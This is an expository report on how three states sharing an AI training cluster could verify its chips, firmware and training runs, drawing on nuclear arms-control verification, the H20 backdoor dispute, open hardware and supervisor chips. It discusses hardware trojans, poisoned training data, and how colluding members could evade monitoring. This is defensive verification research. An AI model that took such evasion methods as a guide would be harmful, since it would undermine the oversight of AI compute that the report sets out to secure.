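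The host, the state that owns the warhead, must be certain that the instrument leaks nothing beyond its pass-or-fail result. The inspector must be confident that the instrument reports the true result and has no hidden switch that turns a fail into a pass. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) explains that either concern is fairly easy to address by itself. Addressing both is difficult because whoever is last to examine the instrument in private could alter it, so each side wants to go last.

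New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, gave the host country considerable control over inspectors' equipment. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could examine it for eight hours and partly take it apart with an inspector present, and stored it between visits. Because the treaty allowed only limited measurements, the inspectors had less need for a thorough check of the equipment. Measuring warheads directly would require a stricter check.

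MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that gives each side what it needs:

1. The two sides design the instrument together, and neither may include a part that the other doesn't fully understand.
2. The host examines and approves several identical copies.
3. The inspector randomly chooses one copy to use and another to take home.
4. The inspector's own specialists take the second copy apart or test it in any way they like.
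5. Both sides test the first copy together and then use it on the warhead.

The inspector never has private access to the copy that measures the warhead, so the host's secrets stay safe. As in the cut-and-choose sampling of chips, the host can't predict which copy the inspector will take apart. Suppose there are ten copies and the host has secretly altered some of them:

| Altered copies | Chance that the host cheats successfully | Chance that the inspector takes home an altered copy |
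|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 28% | 50% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |

The host cheats successfully if the copy in use is altered and the copy the inspector takes home is clean. If five of the ten copies are altered, the chance of this is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. The inspector can improve the odds by taking more copies home. As with chips, this works only if the specialists recognise any alteration and nobody swaps a copy afterwards. MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that guarding the copies could be cumbersome and expensive, and that how random selection would work in practice is poorly understood. The joint test is also awkward, because a realistic one would require kilograms of nuclear material.

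Britain and Norway agreed on a joint design for an instrument and each built a prototype, as Hoibraten (2011) reports. In an exercise that the UK government (2012) described at a meeting on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the host supplied and operated the equipment. In return, it agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection.

Even so, Kütt and Glaser (2019) wrote in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that almost thirty years of research had produced no system that both sides would accept. They blamed distrust of the electronics and proposed using processors designed in the 1970s, before anyone had a reason to tamper with them for this purpose. Their prototype was an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s with a 6502 processor. The 6502 has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped its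 full circuit. It is also so limited that hiding extra functions in its software would be very difficult.

The prototype records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into 12 groups and compares the counts with those from a trusted reference object:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² ÷ Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the count in group i for the object under inspection, and Tᵢ is the count for the reference. A large total means the objects differ. Kütt and Glaser took 150 measurements of a cobalt source that matched the reference and 150 with a weak caesium source added. The two sets of results were clearly separate. A measurement takes two or three minutes, and the program is only about 4,000 bytes long.

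Kütt and Glaser used small laboratory sources and did not measure a warhead. Their instrument needed two newly designed circuit cards, which both sides would have to check. A company still makes the 6502, so the parties would also need evidence that a particular chip was old or matched the known circuit. Kütt and Glaser suggest X-ray microscopy, which is far more practical for a chip with a few thousand transistors than for an accelerator. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) proposes a measurement that needs no trusted digital hardware.

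Old processors can't make training trustworthy in the same way, because they are far too slow. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token. For the 13-billion-parameter model in the data-poisoning experiment, that means:

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

The 6502 in the prototype runs at a million clock cycles a second and needs several cycles for even a simple addition. Even if it could complete one operation per cycle, which it can't, the run would take more than 600 million years. A 6502 could check whether two short fingerprints of a model match, but a newer machine would have to calculate the fingerprints.

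### The H20 and proposals to track chips

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an accelerator the company was selling in China, and told it to explain the chip's alleged vulnerabilities and backdoors and submit supporting material. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. The part of the regulator's statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* identifies no specific flaw. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) mentions that some American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions.

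Nvidia denied the allegation the same evening and again in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that a built-in backdoor would be a gift to hackers, and cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. The post contains no source code, test results or outside audit.

Nvidia would presumably have denied the allegation whether or not it was true, so the denial is weak evidence. China's case is no stronger, because a proposal to add tracking to chips doesn't show that the H20 already had it. The suspicion was not absurd, given known state backdoors such as those in Crypto AG's cipher machines and the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. But as of early December 2026, neither side seems to have published technical evidence about the H20.

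By mid-August 2025, Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using Nvidia's H20 chips, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

Meanwhile, the American proposals have advanced. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. In one version, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

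distance ≤ 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply that takes 10 milliseconds comes from at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The chip's owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer without copying the chip's signing key to another device. The owner has to trust that the code answering these requests does nothing else.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips to prevent smuggling to China. In March 2026 an industry association that includes Nvidia called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) summarises a November interview in which Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements.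 At the time, the bill was one of three chip-security proposals that might be added to the Senate's annual defence bill.

IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of its chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. In its blog post, Nvidia had contrasted hardware backdoors with optional software that the user controls. Fleet Intelligence isn't secret, but for these customers it is no longer optional. The requirement will probably make Chinese officials less willing to rely on Nvidia's assurances, though it does not support the claim about the H20.

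### Where a training cluster differs

In these cases, nobody has publicly demonstrated a deliberate backdoor or been able to prove that there was none. The amount of access still made a large difference. Huawei opened its code, and Britain got ten years of detailed findings that operators could act on, while the H20 dispute has produced little except statements. Members of a joint project would therefore learn more from an evaluation centre like the one in Banbury than from a supplier's promises. They would also need an agreement that no member's export controls could cut the inspectors off.

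A training cluster is easier to check than a warhead in one respect, because the members all receive the model's weights. They can repeat a training step elsewhere and compare billions of numbers, whereas warhead inspectors have to rely on a single pass or fail result because the information barrier must hide almost everything it measures.

MacArthur and colleagues point out that treaty partners also have a reason to behave well because a state that hosts an inspection today will later inspect others. In the three-state cluster, each member would do both at once, hosting inspections of the parts it supplies while inspecting everyone else's.

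However, the members can't keep a cluster sealed between inspections, because suppliers update its firmware and technicians replace parts. The design member's authority to sign firmware updates is a particular problem, and Baker and colleagues warn that an agreement would have to prevent an untrusted designer from abusing it. They also suggest that both sides could work out the expected attestation values together by emulating a correct startup on technology that keeps the code confidential.

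The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, and Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic that preparation could make verifying AI development similarly manageable. But the on-site inspections in the American–Russian treaties mostly used simple measurements, and agreement has been much harder to reach on information barriers, which require inspectors to trust complex electronics. Baker's optimism also depends on someone first developing secure and affordable ways to check AI hardware without exposing its owner's secrets.

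## Open hardware and national chip programmes

Open hardware and national chip programmes are different remedies for untrusted chips, though people often confuse them. Open hardware projects publish a chip's design so that anyone can review it, wherever the chip is made. National programmes aim to make chips at home so that the state doesn't have to trust a foreign supplier. Huawei's Ascend accelerators are a national product with a closed design. OpenTitan, a security chip, has a public design, but most states would have to buy it from abroad. India's SHAKTI processors are both national and open, though Intel made an early one in the United States.

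### What an open instruction set reveals

RISC-V is an open instruction set, a public list of the basic instructions a processor must carry out and the binary code for each. Anyone may build a RISC-V processor without paying for a licence. The instruction that adds the numbers in registers 6 and 7 and puts the sum in register 5 looks like this:

add x5, x6, x7 = 0000000 00111 00110 000 00101 0110011

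This openness lets inspectors read a compiled program instruction by instruction and run it on another company's processor. Nvidia, by contrast, has not fully documented the instructions its accelerators use.

The RISC-V standard defines the result of an add instruction but not the circuit that computes it. A trojan that gave a wrong sum for one rare pair of numbers would violate the standard, but tests would almost certainly miss it. RISC-V also reserves some instruction codes for designers' own instructions, which they need not publish.

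*Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 RISC-V processor cores. Some of them run the GPU's system processor, which can access everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. The design of these cores is closed, so their use of RISC-V is no evidence that they are free of trojans.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

The OpenTitan and Caliptra projects publish their circuit designs. Each design is for a root of trust, a small circuit that checks or records the first firmware a device loads and signs the device's attestation reports.

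Google and its partners spent seven years on OpenTitan, an open chip design maintained by the non-profit lowRISC. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) announced that Chromebooks with the chip were on sale and that Google expected to start using it in its data centres later that year. Nuvoton, a Taiwanese company, produces the chip, but anyone may have the design manufactured elsewhere. The developers run more than 40,000 tests on the design every night. A buyer can also take control of firmware updates, which would suit members who don't want to leave that control with a supplier.

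The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC tested finished chips with lasers and other physical attacks to see whether someone holding the chip could extract its keys or disrupt its programs, according to its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*. The tests are useful evidence about what the server member's technicians could do, but much weaker evidence about hidden trojans, because they did not compare the whole chip with its published design. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* says that the institute worked with Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton, and has since become the project's security testing partner. However, other laboratories can repeat the tests because the test software is public.

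OpenTitan's first product is a separate chip, while Caliptra is a block that companies build into larger chips, including accelerators. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra in 2022. The specification from CHIPS Alliance (2024), the open-source hardware group that hosts Caliptra, lists commitments to use the block in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server products. By August 2026, the developers were preparing to present version 2.2 at a conference where engineers from Intel and Marvell were also due to speak (CHIPS Alliance, 2026). These commitments don't show which chips already contain Caliptra, so the members would have to ask about each model.

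Caliptra is small enough to review thoroughly. The complete version has 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of which handle cryptography and keys, according to the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). Outside firms use formal verification to check parts of Caliptra, and the project publishes its test results.

The closed chip around Caliptra limits what this review can establish. In the simplest arrangement, the surrounding chip measures its own firmware and sends the result to Caliptra, which signs it. A malicious chip could send the fingerprint of the approved firmware and run something else. In a newer arrangement, Caliptra itself loads the firmware of a companion controller, which makes this deception harder, but neither arrangement verifies the circuits that multiply matrices.

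Control of the project could also be a problem for some members. The four founding companies, all American, decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). The licence lets anyone copy and change the design, but the members would then have to maintain and test their own version.

### What stays closed beneath an open design

To turn a published design into a chip, even the most open project normally relies on things it can't publish:

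| Closed part | Usual supplier | What reviewers of the design cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit libraries | The foundry, Arm or Synopsys | The transistors inside each standard cell, and analogue parts such as sources of random noise |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence | Whether the software added anything to the layout |
| Manufacturing process | The foundry | The recipe, including where the dopants go |
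| Separate memory chips | SK hynix, Samsung or Micron | The memory's own control circuits |
| Packaging, testing and first setup | A packaging and testing company | Whether anyone swapped a chip or copied its keys |

Caliptra's specification excludes the foundry's circuit blocks, analogue parts and testing after manufacture. The exclusion of analogue parts matters because the dopant trojan described earlier weakened a random number generator, which a root of trust needs to make keys. Each Caliptra chip also derives its identity from a secret number stored during manufacture, and someone who stole that number might be able to sign false reports even if the chip matched its design. The specification calls security during manufacture critical but doesn't cover it.

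Some of these parts have open alternatives, mainly for old manufacturing processes. The American foundry SkyWater and the German institute IHP have published design rules and cell libraries for 130 nm processes, and free design software can produce layouts for them. A simple gate in one of SkyWater's open libraries takes up about 3.75 square micrometres, so Caliptra's logic would need at least:

1,640,145 × 3.75 µm² ≈ 6.2 mm²

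Memory and wiring would add to this, and the chip would run more slowly than one made on a modern process. The members could probably accept that for a root of trust, which does little work after startup, but an accelerator made this way would be far too slow.

The members would still have to show that the delivered chip matches the design, which is much easier for small chips. Caliptra occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre on a modern process, according to its specification. Imaging one layer of that area at the speed of the 28 nm test described earlier would take about nine hours, compared with 30,000 hours for a large accelerator die. Both would take longer on newer processes.

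Publishing a design also helps attackers. A foundry adding a trojan like A2 could look up what each wire does in the public files instead of having to work it out. For a small chip this risk seems worth accepting, because a capable foundry could probably recover the circuit anyway, while outside reviewers would have little chance without the files.

### Four national programmes

China, the European Union, India and Japan all have programmes to reduce their dependence on foreign chips. The comparisons below use published figures, some of them targets, for different number formats and generations of Nvidia accelerator. They show roughly how far each chip is from Nvidia's, but they can't be used to rank the four programmes.

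| Programme | Chip | Where it is made | Speed compared with an Nvidia accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Huawei Ascend 950DT | China, reportedly by SMIC | About 6% of Rubin's, with 4-bit numbers |
| European Union | SiPearl Rhea1, a general-purpose processor | Taiwan, by TSMC | About 5% of a Hopper's, with 64-bit numbers |
| India | C-DAC AUM, a planned general-purpose processor | Planned for TSMC | About 7% of a Hopper's, with 64-bit numbers |
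| Japan | Preferred Networks MN-Core 2 | Taiwan, by TSMC | About 17% of a B200's, with 16-bit numbers |

China is the only one of the four with a domestic training accelerator in large-scale production. In September 2025 Huawei rated the Ascend 950 at 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second. In January 2026 Nvidia gave a figure of 35 quadrillion for training on Rubin. The first cluster built on the 950DT, the training version, started operating in November 2026 and is meant for foreign customers, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

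Huawei plans to release the next version, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027. Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026) reports that this is three quarters earlier than first planned and that Huawei describes each 960 chip as about twice as good as its predecessor. According to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026), the 960DT's memory will transfer 9.6 terabytes a second, 2.4 times as much as the Ascend 950's. That is less than half the 22 terabytes a second that Nvidia gives for Rubin.

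Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, out of China. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* says the controls pushed Huawei to build a domestic supply chain. But SMIC still uses older ASML machines. Memory seems to be the tightest constraint. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the price of a 950DT card rose above 250,000 yuan ($37,255) in September 2026, up 20% to 50% in two months.

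Huawei has reportedly told some customers for its 960DT to find their own high-bandwidth memory. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes a trade that brings such memory into China through Hong Kong and uses decoy processors. Smuggled memory is worse for security than memory bought openly from a foreign company, because nobody can reliably trace where smuggled memory has been. Huawei is also designing its own memory. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in February 2027 the company will present a design with twice as many data connections as the current standard, but a conference paper is not evidence of mass production.

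The European Union's Rhea1 chip has 80 processor cores designed by Arm. SiPearl, a French company, finished designing the chip in July 2025. It is meant for the general-purpose part of JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany whose main part uses about 24,000 Nvidia accelerators. The plans for JUPITER imply that each Rhea1 will perform about 2 trillion 64-bit operations a second, while each Nvidia accelerator performs about 42 trillion.

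DARE, a more ambitious European project, began in March 2025 with 38 partners and a budget of €240 million. It is developing three RISC-V chips, including one designed for running finished AI models rather than training them. RISC-V frees Europe from foreign licences for the instruction set but doesn't give it a leading foundry. The factory that TSMC and its partners are building in Dresden is planned for processes no more advanced than 12 nm.

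India's government research centre C-DAC designed the AUM processor around Arm cores and TSMC's 5 nm process, with a target of about 4.6 trillion 64-bit operations a second. In December 2025 the government announced DHRUV64, a dual-core, 1 GHz RISC-V processor that is useful for industrial equipment but not for AI training. Tata is building a factory in Gujarat to make chips on 28 nm and older processes, using technology from the Taiwanese company PSMC. The accelerators that the government's AI programme subsidises for Indian developers come from foreign companies.

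Japan is trying to regain the ability to make leading-edge chips. Rapidus, which is heavily funded by the government, made its first 2 nm test transistors in July 2025 and planned mass production for 2027. It relies on IBM's technology and ASML's machines. Japan's next national supercomputer, FugakuNEXT, will combine Fujitsu processors with Nvidia accelerators.

### A chip that only its owner trusts

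For a state acting alone, the argument for a sovereign chip is fairly strong. The state can vet a domestic supplier's staff, inspect its factory and punish it for tampering, and a foreign government can't easily order that supplier to add a backdoor. Domestic production also protects the state from an embargo. The argument is weaker for a chip like Rhea1, which is designed at home but made abroad, because the foreign foundry could still change it.

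In a joint project, the same argument counts against the chip. If the foundry member of the three-state cluster replaced the design member's accelerators with its own, it would no longer have to worry about a foreign design, but the other two would depend on a chip that one partner had both designed and made. The vetting and legal control that reassure the owner also worry everyone else, because a government that can inspect a factory can also give it secret orders.

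A mixed cluster would not solve this. If each of the three members supplied a third of the accelerators, each would distrust the other two-thirds, and every update would combine gradients from all the accelerators.

Sovereign chips are more useful for checking the cluster than for running it. Each member could repeat some training steps at home on chips it trusts and compare the results, as described earlier for rival hardware. If its chips had the rated speed of an Ascend 950DT and the main cluster used Rubin, repeating 1% of the steps at the cluster's pace would take:

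0.01 × 35 ÷ 2 = 17.5% as many chips as the cluster has

For a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, that means 17,500 chips, or about $650 million at the September price. A member willing to take ten times as long would need a tenth as many. The comparison assumes both chips reach their rated speeds, which they rarely do.

### Small trusted chips beside fast untrusted ones

Members could use fast chips they can't inspect, instead of slower ones they can, and have a small open chip supervise them. Petrie and Aarne propose such a supervisor and argue that it would be much easier to audit than an accelerator. It can be smaller and simpler, and its makers can publish the design without revealing an accelerator company's secrets.

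The idea works because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose the accelerator reports that multiplying two n by n matrices, A and B, gives C. A method that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 tests this with a random list r of zeros and ones:

accept if A(Br) = Cr

If C is wrong, at least half of all possible lists will expose the error, so 20 random lists would miss it at most about once in a million times. The full multiplication takes about 2n³ operations, while one test takes about 6n². For n = 12,000, the full multiplication takes about 4,000 times as many operations as one test.

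The test saves more arithmetic than data transfer, because the supervisor still has to read all three matrices. The supervisor would probably have to check a random sample, which could miss a rare trigger. The accelerator must also commit to each answer before it receives r. The comparison needs a tolerance for rounding, which could hide small errors. The test covers only matrix products, so the supervisor would have to check other operations and the training data separately.

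A faster supervisor could repeat part of the work directly. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it should ideally be as fast as one of the 192 main processing units in an Nvidia Blackwell accelerator, which would let it repeat about 0.5% of the calculations. But a faster supervisor would need more silicon, which would make it harder to inspect. One 192nd of Blackwell's roughly 1,600 square millimetres is about 8 square millimetres, more than 30 times Caliptra's area.

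The supervisor also needs reliable access to the data. If it reads the accelerator's memory through untrusted components, those components could send it false values. Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer to put the supervisor where all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass, for example in the network card. The supervisor could then check the accelerator's results without trusting the accelerator itself.

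The members would also have to trust the supervisor. They could inspect random samples, or buy supervisors from three manufacturers and follow the majority when the three give different results. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, add that every party would have to be satisfied with how the supply chain is monitored. That would be demanding, but the monitoring would cover one simple chip rather than every part of an accelerator.

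| Approach | Cost in computing power | Whom or what the members still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Closed accelerators without checks | None | Every supplier |
| One member's national accelerators | About 17 times as many chips, at the Ascend 950DT's rated speed | That member and its foreign suppliers |
| Small open processors only | Impractical: a million at 400 MHz, each doing one operation per cycle, would need about 19 months for the 13-billion-parameter model discussed earlier | The foundry and design software |
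| Repeating every step on rival chips | At least double | That the rivals don't share the same tampering |
| Small supervisors beside closed accelerators | Not yet measured | The supervisors, and any work they don't check |

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would normally accept an extra cost of up to 1–2% for supervision, up to 5% if regulations required it and up to 20% if leaders strongly supported it. A supervisor that checked a large share of the work could cost more than that.

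Time may be a bigger obstacle than speed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with a built-in supervisor would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace existing ones in frontier AI development. Starting sooner would require adding supervisors to accelerators already in use. Replacing the network card seems the most practical way, because some data-centre operators already install cards from a different manufacturer.

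## Sharing trust in a jointly owned cluster

A supervisor chip or a machine that repeats training steps is useful only if the members trust it. Scher and Thiergart's mutually trusted data centre would have the same problem, because all parties would have to be confident that no company in the supply chain, such as Nvidia, TSMC, Micron or Intel, had put a vulnerability into its chips. They write that it is unclear what would give the parties this confidence, and estimate that developing such a data centre would take one to six years.

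Their main concern is that the data centre could leak one state's secret model to another. Members of a joint project already share the model, so they care more about whether the machines give correct answers. Several designs would let them check this without having to trust every supplier, but each depends on its own assumption.

### Dividing control of a checking site

Baker and colleagues suggest that two parties share control of a small cluster. The party doing the checking supplies the chips, guards them and runs the tests. The party being checked controls what leaves the building by limiting outgoing data, blocking radio signals and stopping staff from carrying out storage devices. This works if the checking party has a source of chips it trusts.

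One such site wouldn't satisfy all three members of the example cluster. If the foundry member had made its chips, the design member would have no more reason to trust them than the chips in the main cluster. So each member would need its own site.

A member without enough trusted accelerators could use the same type of accelerator as the main cluster and surround them with processors and network chips from a supplier it trusts. It could also check a few results by emulation. But an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that emulating an AI chip is around 10,000 times slower than running it, so emulating one second of an accelerator's work would take almost three hours.

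### Rival chips that must agree

Aarne and Petrie propose a security processor that rival blocs can trust without trusting each other's chips:

1. The blocs agree on one specification.
2. Each bloc designs and makes its own processor to that specification.
3. All data passes through both processors.
4. A simple circuit compares their outputs and locks the device if they differ.

A backdoor in one processor then achieves nothing unless the other has a matching one. Countries outside both blocs can rely on the device too, as long as the blocs don't collude. The members must also trust the specification, because two processors without backdoors would still both reproduce any mistake in it.

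Someone could still tamper with the comparison circuit. Aarne and Petrie would protect it with several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They expect this duplication to be affordable and give the example of security costs rising from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price, though these figures are illustrative rather than measured.

The same method would not work well for accelerators. Those from rival vendors round differently, so their outputs would rarely match exactly, and buying two of each would at least double the cost.

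Aarne and Petrie think the design suits two blocs best. With three members, the project would have to choose a voting rule:

| Rule for three processors | Members needed to pass a false result | Members needed to stop the device |
|---|---|---|
| All three outputs must match | 3 | 1 |
| Two matching outputs are enough | 2 | 2 |

Requiring all three processors to match gives the best protection against hidden tampering, but any member could then halt the cluster by making its own processor fail. The processors would also have to come from different factories, because if the foundry member made all three, it could alter them all in the same way.

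In another arrangement, each bloc builds the enclosures that protect the other bloc's chips, so each has a reason to make them impossible for the other to open secretly. The shared cluster has only one operator, so the design and foundry members could build the enclosures for machines that the server member looks after. The members would have to keep the builders away from the finished machines, because a builder could leave a weakness on purpose and exploit it later.

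Aarne and Petrie advise against this arrangement for the processor that authorizes an accelerator to run. A bloc that built a hidden flaw into that processor might be able to switch off its rival's chips.

### Inspectors inside the factory

The members could also watch the small security chips being made. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each major bloc keep a representative at every production site, which would also have cameras and background checks for staff. Manufacturing machines could be locked to the approved design, so that changing it would require an international official's permission. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every chip at a randomly assigned site.

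An attacker would have to alter the production equipment unnoticed, rig the draw so that the bad chips went to a testing site it controlled, and hope that none of them were sampled for imaging. Aarne and Petrie consider this extremely difficult. They also recommend regular authorised tests in which groups such as intelligence agencies try to compromise the production process and earn a reward if they succeed.

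An attacker would also have difficulty keeping a change to a chip's design secret inside the factory. A person with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally learn of such a change, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. This is less reassuring if the foundry member's government ordered the change and chose loyal staff to carry it out.

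*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes chip factory inspections among ten ways to verify an AI agreement, but warns that states may find on-site inspections intrusive. A leading-edge foundry would probably object more strongly than a small factory making security chips, because it also has to protect other customers' secrets. The members may therefore be able to oversee the security chips closely but the accelerators much less so.

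### Watching accelerators from outside

According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a determined state could probably defeat the security of current AI chips. This is a reason to put the monitoring equipment outside the accelerator.

The supervisor chip described in the previous section is part of a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a guarantee processor checks that the accelerator follows agreed rules, and a secure enclosure surrounds both chips. In the "Interlock" version, the guarantee processor sits on the accelerator's data path and can record or block what passes, as long as the accelerator has no other way to communicate.

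A joint project mainly needs evidence of what its accelerators did during its own training run, so it could use simpler enclosures that only show signs of tampering. Controlling what an accelerator does in future requires an enclosure that also disables it permanently when somebody breaks in.

Baker and colleagues describe separate devices that could be added to existing machines. Network taps copy a random sample of the data that servers exchange. Tapping the links between accelerators would reveal more, but those links are proprietary and carry terabytes a second. Even at 100 gigabytes a second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a small share of the data. The taps also need unencrypted traffic or the decryption keys, and either could help an outside thief.

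Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use, from which inspectors can estimate how much work a chip did:

operations ≈ energy used × operations per unit of energy

The last term is hard to estimate precisely. A chip can use anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of its peak capacity, and Meta's throughput while training Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Sensors might reveal a large secret computation, but they would almost certainly miss a trojan as small as the one in the traffic-sign experiment.

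A cheaper option is to monitor only the data centre's external connection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that fingerprints and timestamps all traffic in and out, so that the operator can later show that its declared work matches the traffic. If the members discovered a trojan, they could search the stored traffic for the commands that activated it, and use the fingerprints to check whether anyone had edited that traffic. The gateway would not record anything that happened entirely inside the cluster.

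| Tampering | Network taps | Power sensors | Repeating training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storage device swaps in poisoned text | Yes, if the tap sits after the device and samples the right data | No | Yes, if the checkers repeat an affected step |
| A large undeclared computation runs beside the training | Probably, if it uses the network | Probably | No, unless it changes the weights |
| A chip or kernel calculates slightly wrong gradients | No | No | Yes, if the error is larger than normal rounding differences |
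| Somebody sends a command to a trojan | They may record it, but nobody may recognise it | No | Only if the trojan then changes the training |

Outside monitoring isn't enough to detect wrong gradients, for example. A gradient is a long list of numbers, and a tampered list has the same length and format as a correct one, so somebody has to calculate the correct gradient to tell them apart.

The taps can improve that comparison by recording the data a server received and the gradient it sent, so that a mismatch can be traced to one server rather than the whole cluster. For a 13-billion-parameter model, a full set of 16-bit gradients is 26 gigabytes per step, so the taps could save only a few complete examples. Baker and colleagues also propose re-running sampled kernels to check that a chip's instructions do what its designer says. The problem of determining from tapped data whether a cluster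 ran only its declared code is still unsolved.

### Which member can catch which

In the three-state cluster, suppose each member can repeat training steps at home on accelerators from a supplier it trusts. The table lists what else the members could find if one of them tampered:

| Tampering | What each partner could find alone | What the partners could find together |
|---|---|---|
| The design member hides a function in the chip, firmware or compiler | Foundry member: suspicious circuits in the layout, though it doesn't know their purpose. Server member: unusual traffic or commands | They could link a suspicious circuit to the machine's behaviour, but would need the design member's source to be sure |
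| The foundry member alters the chips | Design member: little without finished chips to inspect. Server member: a few chips that differ from the rest, but not a change to all of them | Most changes that imaging can show, using the server member's chips and the design member's layout |
| The server member alters firmware, memory or wiring | Design member: replaced accelerator firmware, through attestation. Foundry member: almost nothing | Swapped accelerators, using factory records, and added devices or altered BMC firmware if they may inspect the site |

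Collusion between two members removes many of these checks:

| Colluding members | What they could hide | What the third member still has |
|---|---|---|
| Design and foundry | A trojan that is in both the layout and the chip, so that imaging finds a perfect match | The server member controls the machines and can install its own taps |
| Foundry and server | Altered chips that forge attestation reports, with clean chips handed over for imaging | The design member has the true layout, but its own staff must choose the samples |
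| Design and server | Tampered firmware with a valid signature, on machines that only they can touch | The foundry member has only its repeated steps, based on records from the other two |

The foundry member is in the weakest position because it has no access to the machines after delivery. It can insist on a continuous series of checkpoints from the agreed starting weights to the finished model, but the colluders could splice together pieces of different training runs, and random checks would probably miss the few splices. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend testing every segment in a way that takes little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. The foundry member would be safer with its own staff and taps at the site from the start.

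A member can catch tampering that changes the weights, even if two partners collude, provided it has accelerators that neither of them supplied, genuine records, and a say in choosing the random numbers. Without those accelerators, it would be relying on the partners it suspects.

### Repairs and updates after the inspection

A training cluster needs constant repairs. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have about 47 unexpected interruptions a day. Many of these don't require anyone to open a server, but inspectors could hardly supervise all the repairs that do. Aarne and Petrie suggest having devices log when they are switched off, so that the operator has to explain each gap, and sending failed devices to a trusted site for destruction. The project could also keep spare servers running and open sealed servers only on fixed days.

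Firmware updates raise the same question as the matching processors. In flexHEG, a device accepts an update only if enough of the agreed parties have approved it. Requiring all three members to sign lets any one of them block an urgent security fix, while requiring only two signatures lets two colluding members install a backdoor. Requiring all three seems better for a training run, because the members could pause the run while they argued about a fix.

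Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing machines would take one to three years, and that replacing the chips with more secure ones would take two to five. Close monitoring could require a device for every accelerator. Those devices could themselves contain backdoors, so Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs that all parties have examined. Inspecting a tap would reveal far fewer commercial secrets than inspecting an accelerator, which is a strong argument for starting with taps.

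### What to do about an unclear alarm

Most alarms will probably have innocent causes. At the rate Google expected, silent data corruption would affect training roughly 35 times a year. Suppose the members also see a 10% chance that a partner will cause one mismatch during the year, and that their checks are equally likely to catch either kind. The chance that any given alarm is sabotage would be:

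0.1 ÷ (35 + 0.1) ≈ 0.3%

One mismatch is therefore weak evidence of sabotage, and repeating the calculation on other chips, as described earlier, should explain most of them.

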